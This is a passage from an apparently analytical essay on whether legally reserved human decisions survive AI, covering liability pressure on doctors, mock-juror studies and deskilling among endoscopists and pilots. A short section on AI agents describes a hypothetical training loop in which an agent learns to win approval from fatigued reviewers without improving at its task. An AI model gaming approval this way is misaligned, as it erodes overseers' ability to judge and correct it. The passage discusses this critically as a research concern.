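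Colorado's rules come closest to changing how an employer staffs its decisions, because they call for evidence of reviewers' time and authority. None of the measures sets a maximum caseload or stops a manager from penalising reviewers who disagree with the machine. An organisation can therefore meet most of the requirements by keeping better records, without changing the fourth and fifth steps of the ratchet.

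### Systems that governments and leagues withdrew

Decisions that have shifted to an algorithm can be returned to humans, sometimes quickly. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The algorithm lowered about 39% of A-level grades, which decide university places. Students protested, and four days after the results came out the government let them have their teachers' grades wherever these were higher. This was easy to do because every teacher had proposed grades before the algorithm ran.

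Australia took much longer to withdraw its "robodebt" scheme. Welfare officials used to check by hand whether people's reported income matched their tax records. From 2016, software did this by spreading annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. Recipients had to prove the debts wrong. The welfare agency went from sending about 20,000 letters a year to about 20,000 a week. It stopped relying on averaged income in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case, and the government later agreed to refund more than A$700 million.

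Poland abolished its profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out the use of people's data in a statute. The clerks who rarely changed a profile played little part in that decision. In all three countries, the pressure to withdraw the system came from outside the office that used it, through courts or public anger. All three systems had serious faults, so their withdrawal is weak evidence of what would happen to a system that did decide better.

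In 2023, baseball's top minor league let cameras call every pitch in some games each week and used human umpires, whose calls could be challenged, in the others. The cameras applied the defined strike zone more accurately than umpires did, but players and fans preferred the challenge system, and in June 2024 the league adopted it for every game. The league still had umpires who had kept calling pitches for part of every week, and no rival league could gain by automating first.

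## How liability law presses professionals to follow the machine

A doctor who overrules a better machine and turns out to be wrong may have to defend that choice to a jury. Fear of this could make professionals follow a machine even where no rule requires it and no competitor threatens them, and the fourth premise of the argument against survival relies partly on that fear. Baseball could keep its umpires without worrying about the courts because players don't sue over missed strikes.

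### The tugboat without a radio

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence, or malpractice, must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused an injury. A bad outcome is not enough, because careful doctors also make mistakes. Most disputes about new technology concern the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would do.

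The leading American case on how technology changes that standard is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932. Four years earlier, the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* had gone to sea without a working radio, missed the storm warnings and met disaster in a gale. Few coastal tugs carried radios for this purpose, so the owners could say they had followed the custom of their trade. Judge Learned Hand ruled against them, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must decide what care requires.

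Hand later expressed the idea as a formula: leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose an AI reading of a scan costs $20 and prevents one missed cancer in every 1,000 scans, and each missed cancer causes an average loss of $500,000. The expected benefit is $500 a scan, so a hospital that doesn't use the AI looks negligent.

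American courts long treated medicine as an exception and let doctors defend themselves by showing that their colleagues did the same. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, describe how that protection weakened. By 2009 almost half the states had adopted a test of reasonable care instead. Even under the old rule, custom did not always protect doctors. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held that eye doctors should have given a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. Critics attacked the decision, and no other court followed it directly.

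Froomkin and colleagues say that courts required X-rays for suspected fractures very soon after the technology appeared. Some of the cases they cite suggest a slower change. In 1910, 15 years after the discovery of X-rays, a Washington court refused to treat the failure to take an X-ray as negligence in itself. In 1928, an Oregon court accepted that such a failure could support a claim.

Liability can also keep professionals using a machine that is no better than the alternative. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undermined this finding, but juries went on finding against doctors in such cases, and hospitals still use the monitors in about 85% of American births.

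### From better diagnosis to a closed loop

Froomkin and colleagues consider an AI that makes significantly fewer diagnostic errors than doctors. This was largely a prediction when they wrote, but it now looks well supported for diagnosis from a written record. Once the evidence is public, a hospital that relies on doctors alone risks liability with every diagnosis, because an injured patient's lawyer can point to the better method. A clinic can send its scans to an AI over the internet, so it can't easily argue that the equipment was too expensive or too hard to learn. Froomkin and colleagues therefore expect hospitals and insurers to require AI, at first as an assistant.

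The law should require both doctor and machine as long as the two together do better than the machine alone. When the machine alone does as well as the pair, it meets the standard of care by itself. Following it then lowers a doctor's liability risk, but overriding it exposes her to "a terrible malpractice risk", even if she has good grounds to think she is right.

The hospital now pays for both the AI and the doctors, and it can save money only by employing fewer doctors. Those who remain check more cases and give each one less attention. Students avoid a specialty that seems to have no future, and medical schools stop hiring people to teach it.

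When doctors follow the AI's diagnoses, later AI systems lose an independent source of data. Diagnostic AI has mostly learned from images that panels of doctors labelled. Suppose an AI wrongly reads a rare kind of shadow as harmless. Nobody orders a biopsy, the record lists the patient as healthy, and the next model is trained on that record. If doctors still made their own diagnoses, some would order the biopsy and expose the mistake.

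This last step is the least certain. A hospital could discover the error by checking which patients later fell ill, without a doctor rereading the scans. Froomkin and colleagues reply that databases linking images to later outcomes were uncommon, but hospitals can fix that. They also concede that cost alone could push hospitals the same way. On their account, malpractice law speeds up a change that competition might cause anyway.

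### Seventy per cent sure

Consider a doctor who is 70% sure that the AI's recommendation is wrong and her own is right. The patient will be harmed if she chooses the wrong one. Suppose that if harm follows, a court holds her liable 10% of the time when she followed the AI and 60% of the time when she overrode it. As a share of a full award, her expected liability is

following the AI: 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07

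overriding it: 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18

She therefore has a legal incentive to follow the AI, even though she believes doing so raises the patient's risk of harm from 30% to 70%.

More generally, let *p* be her confidence that the AI is wrong, *a* the chance of liability if she follows it into harm and *b* the chance if she overrides it into harm. Overriding is legally safer only if

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

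Here that threshold is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. If she thought only of the patient, and both mistakes were equally harmful, she would override whenever *p* exceeded 50%. When *p* is between 50% and 86%, fear of liability pushes her towards the treatment she thinks is worse.

That is bad for patients only if her confidence is justified. If doctors who feel 70% sure are right in only 40% of such cases, pressure to follow the machine helps their patients. Research on overrides gives some reason to expect such overconfidence. But the pressure ought to be weaker when a doctor knows a decisive fact that the machine lacks, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. If a jury that heard about such a fact would hold her liable only 15% of the time, the threshold would fall to 60%. So how strongly the law presses doctors to follow AI depends on how well juries distinguish a good reason from a hunch.

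Insurance usually pays the award, so the doctor herself loses less money than the example implies. But a lawsuit can still worry her for years and damage her reputation.

### What mock jurors do

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first experiment on this question, run in March 2020. American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

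Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with data from 2023. The table gives the average American ratings, and higher numbers mean less blame.

| Treatment the doctor gave | Treatment the AI recommended | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
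| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, whichever treatment she gave. Giving the standard treatment raised it by only 0.68 and 0.29. Standard treatment was the safe choice under the old custom rule, but in these experiments a doctor who gave it against the AI's advice was rated no higher than one who followed the AI's advice to give a nonstandard treatment.

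However, the effect of the AI's advice fell by about two-thirds in three years. In 2023, even the lowest average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant did not clearly condemn any of the doctors.

German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German doctors. On average, these doctors gave 6.03 to a doctor who accepted standard advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it, about the same gap as among Americans in 2023. The pressure to follow AI is therefore probably not unique to American juries.

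Figures from radiology are closer to the worked example. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in May 2025 in which 1,334 American adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from AZmed, which sells radiology software, 72.9% sided against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the bleed, and 50.0% did when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

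With these percentages as *b* and *a*, a radiologist would need to be about 59% sure that the AI was wrong about a bleed, or about 55% sure that it was wrong about the cancer, before overriding it became legally safer. This asymmetry is much smaller than the one in the invented example. The calculation covers only missed disease. A radiologist who overrides the AI by raising a false alarm may face little risk of a lawsuit.

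Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced blame. When the radiologist had dismissed a correct AI warning about a bleed, the share of participants siding against him fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the share fell from half to one-third when the AI had also missed the bleed. Both radiologists benefited, so the threshold for overriding stays at about 59%. Citing the AI's error rate will probably become a weaker defence as AI improves, because a jury will find it harder to forgive someone for ignoring a machine that rarely raises false alarms.

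The same group found a more promising defence in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026. Mock jurors considered a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with it. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after the single reading, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

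The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so jurors seem to have given him credit for forming his own opinion first. Fear of liability could give hospitals a reason to protect independent judgment. But as Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a second reading takes time, and each practice has to weigh that against the legal benefit. A hospital that bought AI to get through scans faster may not think a second reading is worthwhile.

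All these participants read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also settle without a jury.

### What courts have done so far

By late 2026 there was very little case law to compare with the experiments. Tacconelli and colleagues say there have been too few real negligence cases about medical AI to study how courts decide them. There is also no good public evidence that malpractice insurers have begun to require doctors to follow AI, which Froomkin and colleagues expected them to do.

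Lawsuits over new imaging technology often come late. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit took over ten years to arrive for ultrasound, eight for CT scans and four for MRI. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared more than 40 AI-based devices by 2019, so the lack of court decisions is beginning to count as evidence against the prediction of rapid legal change. That evidence is weak, because cases that settle leave no ruling.

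Older cases suggest that following a machine may be less safe for doctors than the worked example assumes. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* points out that courts have let patients sue professionals who relied on an incomplete intake form, and have been reluctant to excuse doctors on the grounds that a drug company gave inadequate warnings or a manufacturer made a mistake. If courts treat AI the same way, a doctor who follows bad advice may face a chance of liability well above the example's 10%. If that chance were 40%, and the chance of liability for wrongly overriding the machine stayed at 60%, she would override once she was 60% sure the advice was wrong.

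Doctors may also get used to disagreeing with AI. Radiologists at a British hospital were at first slightly wary of contradicting software that sorted chest X-rays, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026). They soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images. Patients in the study expected people to become less forgiving as confidence in the software grew.

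### When following AI becomes a duty

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that AI's better average results do not by themselves create a duty in English law to follow it. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did (*Bolam*, 1957) and that opinion can withstand logical scrutiny (*Bolitho*, 1997).

Berz argues that a doctor has no duty to rely on an AI unless its use is lawful and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service, has endorsed it. The duty also depends on doctors knowing in advance what the AI is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly, and on their being able to understand in clinical terms why it makes a recommendation. If these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the AI must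 give a reason beyond unease, such as that the patient belongs to a group the AI was never tested on. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI.

She argues that an AI can beat the average doctor without beating the doctor in question, and that a good average can hide worse results for minorities or people with rare diseases. The point about minorities seems stronger to me, because a hospital can measure whether an AI fails a particular group of patients. A doctor may well be better than average, but that is hard to establish, as it was for the bail judges.

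Her demand for an explanation is less convincing. She accepts that doctors can rely on a drug without knowing the details of its trials, because they know it met clear standards of safety and effectiveness. An AI that had passed equally demanding trials would seem to deserve the same trust, even if nobody could explain a particular answer. If courts accepted this reasoning, better trials could create the duty she resists. She also expects that practices that are optional today may become part of ordinary competence.

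Berz's framework would still change the incentives before then. She wants doctors to record how they weighed the AI's advice whether or not they accepted it, which would remove some of the extra work of disagreeing. She also thinks that blindly accepting a recommendation that contradicts the patient's symptoms may itself be negligent.

### The person nearest the machine

Liability can also keep people in place. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Army board treated the tactical director much like a moral crumple zone when it recommended a reprimand after a Patriot missile system shot down an American F-18.

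Froomkin and colleagues apply the idea to a doctor who has to check more and more AI diagnoses while her legal responsibility stays the same. Suppose a radiologist signs 50,000 AI readings a year at two minutes each, which is about 1,700 hours of work. If the AI misses disease in one scan in 1,000 and she catches a tenth of those errors, she signs 45 readings a year that miss disease.

The hospital and the software company may both want to keep the radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* notes that courts and legislatures have been reluctant to extend liability to software developers, and that this uncertainty can lead injured patients to sue doctors and hospitals instead. In a European survey described in *Radiologist burnout* (2026), 41% of radiologists thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for an AI's errors, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility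 with the manufacturer.

This pressure protects the human's job without protecting her judgment. If she is there mainly to take responsibility, she can do that in 90 seconds per file, and compliance becomes nominal. The job may not last either. Froomkin and colleagues expect that doctors will eventually rebel, that the cost of insuring them will cancel out the savings, or that AI will become reliable enough for hospitals and insurers to do without them.

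### Changing the rules of liability

One remedy is to protect doctors who overrule the machine. Froomkin and colleagues consider a rule under which an override counts as malpractice only if it is grossly negligent, while doctors remain liable for failing to use AI or for following it when they should not have. Suppose that, in the worked example, this rule cuts the chance of liability after a harmful override from 60% to 5%. The doctor is then legally safer overriding the AI if she thinks it has more than a 33% chance of being wrong, down from 86%, so she may be safer overriding it even when she thinks it is probably right. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule would invite too many overrides. The threshold matches the patient's interest only if harmful overrides and harmful decisions to follow the AI carry the same chance of liability. A narrower protection for overrides with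 a recorded, patient-specific reason therefore looks better than general immunity.

Another approach is to make the organisation pay. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, points out that a victim can usually identify the enterprise more easily than the employee who worked with the AI, and that the enterprise usually has more money. But under German law, an employer is liable only if it was at fault itself, for instance by supervising badly. The law presumes this fault in some cases. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022, but the EU abandoned it in 2025.

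Enterprise liability, under which the hospital pays for every mistake, would stop doctors from being held liable for the AI's errors, but it could also remove a reason for employing them. The hospital would have an incentive to use whatever makes the fewest mistakes. If that is the AI alone, the hospital may order its doctors to follow the AI or do without them. No-fault funds, which compensate patients regardless of who was to blame, would have a similar effect. Florida and Virginia have such funds for certain birth injuries.

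Froomkin and colleagues prefer a standard of care that always requires both an AI and a doctor who takes a meaningful part in the diagnosis. A machine alone could then never meet the standard, however accurate it became. Courts would decide what counts as "meaningful", and a doctor who overrode the AI would have to justify her decision by ordinary standards. This proposal comes closest to using malpractice law to reserve decisions for humans.

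They admit it would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for the AI without saving on doctors, and some patients might be unable to afford the resulting care. They also don't expect it to be permanent. If doctors' overrides do more harm than good, the rule would also give today's patients worse diagnoses so that future systems could have independent data.

Froomkin and colleagues also discuss a cheaper idea, taxing medical AI to pay for a small corps of expert radiologists. The radiologists would check the machines' accuracy, create new training data and be available in emergencies. The corps could preserve much of the knowledge that Froomkin and colleagues fear losing, but most patients would still get their diagnosis from the machine.

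## How human deciders lose the ability to decide

The idea of taxing medical AI to pay for a corps of expert radiologists comes from a fear that other radiologists will forget how to read scans. In the fifth premise of the argument against survival, this fear applies to every human decider who leaves the decision to a machine.

### What automation leaves for people

The problem is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants. She pointed out that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as he can, then leaves them the tasks he can't work out how to automate. The operators still have to handle emergencies, which are harder than routine work, but they no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them.

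Existing skills can fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only monitored a process for a long time may perform like a novice, and will have to take over just when something has gone wrong.

Newcomers may never acquire the skill. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which the next generation would not have. She doubted that classroom teaching could supply those skills, because people remember this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens.

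A skilled person can also lack knowledge of the situation. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who steps in when an alarm sounds hasn't had that time. A loan officer who knows her job well may still be lost if she receives a file after the bank's software has been negotiating with the applicant for three weeks. An hour spent reading the file might help her, though more training would not.

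Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor the machine effectively. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. And if a plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting the computer's decisions.

### Ten cases a year

Suppose 20 loan officers share 10,000 applications a year, so each decides 500. The bank then lets a model decide the 98% it handles best. The officers are left with the 200 hardest cases, or ten each. Even if one officer decided all 200, that would be less than half the number each officer used to decide in a year.

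Ten cases a year are also too few for an officer to learn how good she is. If she is right 60% of the time, she will get at least eight out of ten right in about one year in six, and may conclude that she is doing well. If a newcomer needs 1,000 cases to become competent, learning the job used to take two years and would now take a century.

The example assumes only reserved cases give practice. An officer may learn something from carefully reading files the model has already decided, but the pressure on staffing makes careful reading unlikely.

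### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI makes experts worse comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Whether it was on depended on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

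In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate as before.

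The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tiredness or haste could explain the drop. He doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

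Another result supports his caution. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also below the earlier 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. If it helped that much in Poland and nothing else had changed, detection with AI should have gone up. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the heavier caseload or a different mix of patients.

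Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% before to 39.5% during, then fell to 36.3% after, but their final rate was about the same as their first after adjustment for differences between patients.

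The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss, but it was a weak test for the experts. The AI didn't improve their results even while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over almost two years could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues have the same worry about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection also didn't decline after AI was introduced.

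The two results could both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone. That would weaken the fifth premise, because a hospital could restore its doctors' performance by switching the software off. But doctors would not recover this way at a hospital that kept the software. Neither study measured whether doctors who use AI still notice what it misses, which is the ability that matters most if decisions are to stay reserved for humans.

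Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### What pilots forget

Aviation has a longer record, which suggests that pilots' thinking skills fade faster than their ability to control the aircraft by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, even though most rarely practised without any aids.

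The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged where they had to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. When the researchers secretly introduced an altimeter fault, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

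Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills only if they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the study was small and did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so some may always have been poor at navigation.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. These results don't really contradict the 747 study, which counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet in altitude. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that 30 airline pilots flying basic manoeuvres without automation fell below the standard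 for an airline pilot's licence.

Most decisions that laws reserve for humans are the kind that the 747 pilots handled badly. A judge or a loan officer has to notice that something doesn't fit, look for other evidence and work out what it means, with no manual skill to fall back on.

### Newcomers who learn with AI

People who start their careers with AI may not develop the skills that experts can lose. Students may also avoid a specialty that seems to have no future.

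Researchers at Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. According to Scientific American, those who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI's work needs. The trial covered a single task, so it gives little evidence of what the engineers would know after a year.

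A larger trial suggests that the effect depends on how the AI helps. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and roughly the same in the exam.

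This may explain why the results for trainee endoscopists look better. Software that draws a box around a growth shows the trainee what she has just overlooked, and she still has to examine the bowel herself. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with such software did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but it looked back at the records of only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that AI helps trainees while it is on, but called its effect on their later unaided work the priority for future research.

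### Approving what an agent does

AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, may be especially hard to oversee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can review them and keeps asking for approval, so people stop reading closely. They then spend less time looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, and become less able to judge the next request.

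Training could make this worse. Suppose a tired reviewer approves a plan because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. If the developer treats her approval as a sign of success, the next version of the agent will produce more plans like it. The agent would get better at winning approval without getting better at the task.

Mitchell and colleagues offer no new data, and they present the training loop only as a possibility. They also treat lapses of attention and loss of skill together, although the two have different remedies. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention by late afternoon may recover overnight, but rest won't restore her skill if she hasn't done the work herself for five years.

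Mitchell and colleagues consider the reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This shows that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Developers could, for example, have agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. That would reduce fatigue, but it would also leave the reviewer with a few hard cases and little practice, as in the loan office.

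### How the gap widens without a better machine

When people lose skill, a machine can look better even if nobody improves it. Suppose the bank's model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an officer overrides it in 60. At first, she corrects 35 errors and creates 25, so the two together are right in 960 cases. Some years later, after losing some of her skill, she still overrides 60 cases but corrects only 25 errors and creates 35. The total falls to 940, so the bank would now do better using the model alone.

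The loan officer's manager sees that her overrides do harm and discourages them. She then reads files less carefully because she expects to sign anyway, and her judgment gets worse. When the legislature reviews the law that requires her signature, the bank can truthfully show that human review makes lending decisions worse. Legislators will not see from the figures that she was useful before the bank took away her chance to practice.

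The same thing can distort research. In the Polish study, a comparison limited to the period after the software arrived would suggest that AI raised adenoma detection from 22.4% to 25.3% of examinations. But the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they ever used AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. If the caseload caused the drop instead, the trials don't have this problem. Testing doctors before they are exposed to AI would help settle this, but that becomes harder every year.

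Patients need whichever method works better now, so a hospital can't justify refusing to use AI on the grounds that its doctors used to be better. But a legislature choosing whether to keep a decision reserved for humans should ask how well people decide when they are in practice, and what it would take to keep them in practice.

### What it costs to keep people in practice

The most direct remedy is to have people decide some cases without the machine. If the 20 loan officers each took 90 routine cases on top of their ten hard ones, they would decide another 1,800 a year. If they were wrong in 5% of those cases and the model would have been wrong in 1%, this would cause 72 extra wrong decisions a year. A bank might accept that, but a hospital would have to tell some patients that they were getting a less accurate diagnosis so that their doctors could maintain their skills.

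The Polish results also cast doubt on whether unaided cases are enough. The doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the months after it was introduced, far more than any practice scheme is likely to require, yet their detection rate fell. If the fall was real, a likely explanation is that they had become less attentive. In that case, promptly telling them what they had missed might help more than extra cases.

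To keep up operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, a simulator. For work done from files, closed cases can serve as the simulator, and practising on them harms no one. The bank could keep four officers and give each of them 50 real cases and 450 old ones a year, which would restore the original 500. But nine-tenths of their work would be practice, and the four could take over only a fifth of the bank's applications if the model failed. Old cases also prepare officers only for problems that someone has already recognised. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for one has to teach general strategies.

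Another option is to have the human decide before she sees the machine's answer. This gives her practice and protects her from anchoring, but it saves none of her time. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing all 10,000 applications this way would take about 3,300 hours a year, and reviewing a random tenth would take about 330. If an employer has both aided and unaided work, rotating people between them costs less. *Flying the Needles* suggests moving long-haul pilots to short-haul routes more often, though an airline may have to train them on another aircraft.

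Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the machine's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Similarly, for about two decades, airport security software has added images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and recorded whether the screener notices. This gives screeners practice at spotting threats they would otherwise rarely see, and it costs little because the screeners are already there.

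Aviation has kept up practice for longer than almost any other industry. For decades, airlines have sent pilots back to simulators for training and tests, usually at least once a year. A 2013 rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, made airlines put more emphasis on manual handling and stall recovery. All American airlines must follow it, so none can undercut the others by skipping the training.

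Regular training has not solved the problem, though. In the 747 study, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar faults.

Practice on ordinary flights is much less secure, because regulators mostly just recommend it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) is guidance, and the EU regulator EASA's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) states that its recommendations are not mandatory. In a survey of just over 20 airlines, reported in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), most respondents wanted pilots to practise on real flights, but according to comments in the survey, many airlines discourage or forbid it. Some pilots also avoid flying by hand because the airline's monitoring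 software may flag their deviations, much as a loan officer avoids overrides that her manager will count. Less experienced pilots reportedly get less practice, although they need it most.

No hospital or bank appears to have protected its staff's judgment from AI with a sustained programme like aviation's. They have less incentive to do so. A pilot who can't fly may die with the passengers in a widely reported crash, but a loan officer who has forgotten how to read a balance sheet may go unnoticed for years.

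### When a lost skill matters

People have given up many skills without much harm. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures in their heads, and nobody proposes to make them practise. If a machine does a job reliably and another machine can replace it when it breaks, preserving the human skill may be a waste of money.

The loss matters more when people have to step in quickly and have no other backup. The US Navy largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then brought the training back about a decade later, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Officers who lose GPS in the middle of an ocean need to know already how to navigate without it, whereas a bank whose model fails can stop lending for a week or use another bank's model.

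Losing the skill also matters if people must still decide the cases the machine can't, or check whether it has gone wrong. Patriot's crews had to recognise the rare friendly aircraft that their software mistook for a missile, and they had little practice at this. A hospital can check some of its AI's diagnoses against what later happens to patients, so it may need fewer people skilled at diagnosis. A court can't check a sentence that way, because no later event shows what the right sentence was. If judges forgot how to weigh a sentence, there would be no independent standard for judging the machine.

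Whether a skill is worth preserving depends on why the law reserved the decision for humans. The legal requirement alone is not enough, since it would be circular to train 20 loan officers for years only to make the signatures it requires meaningful. If the legislature reserved lending decisions for humans because they used to be more accurate, it could let the skill lapse once a model reliably does better and the bank has a backup. If it reserved verdicts for jurors so that a government could not imprison people without the cooperation of ordinary citizens, jurors still need to be able to follow the evidence, because a jury that can only repeat a machine's verdict does not constrain whoever controls the machine.

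## Reservations that have lasted, and what they have in common

Competition, liability, time pressure and lost skill all push decisions away from people. Yet people have kept some tasks for decades that a machine or a cheaper method could do, at least in part. These cases matter because the strong version of the argument that reservations cannot last is true only if every reservation fails once a machine decides better. Some of the cases fit that argument only loosely, since a petrol attendant, for instance, decides very little, and nobody has built a machine to replace an electorate.

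### Petrol in New Jersey and Oregon

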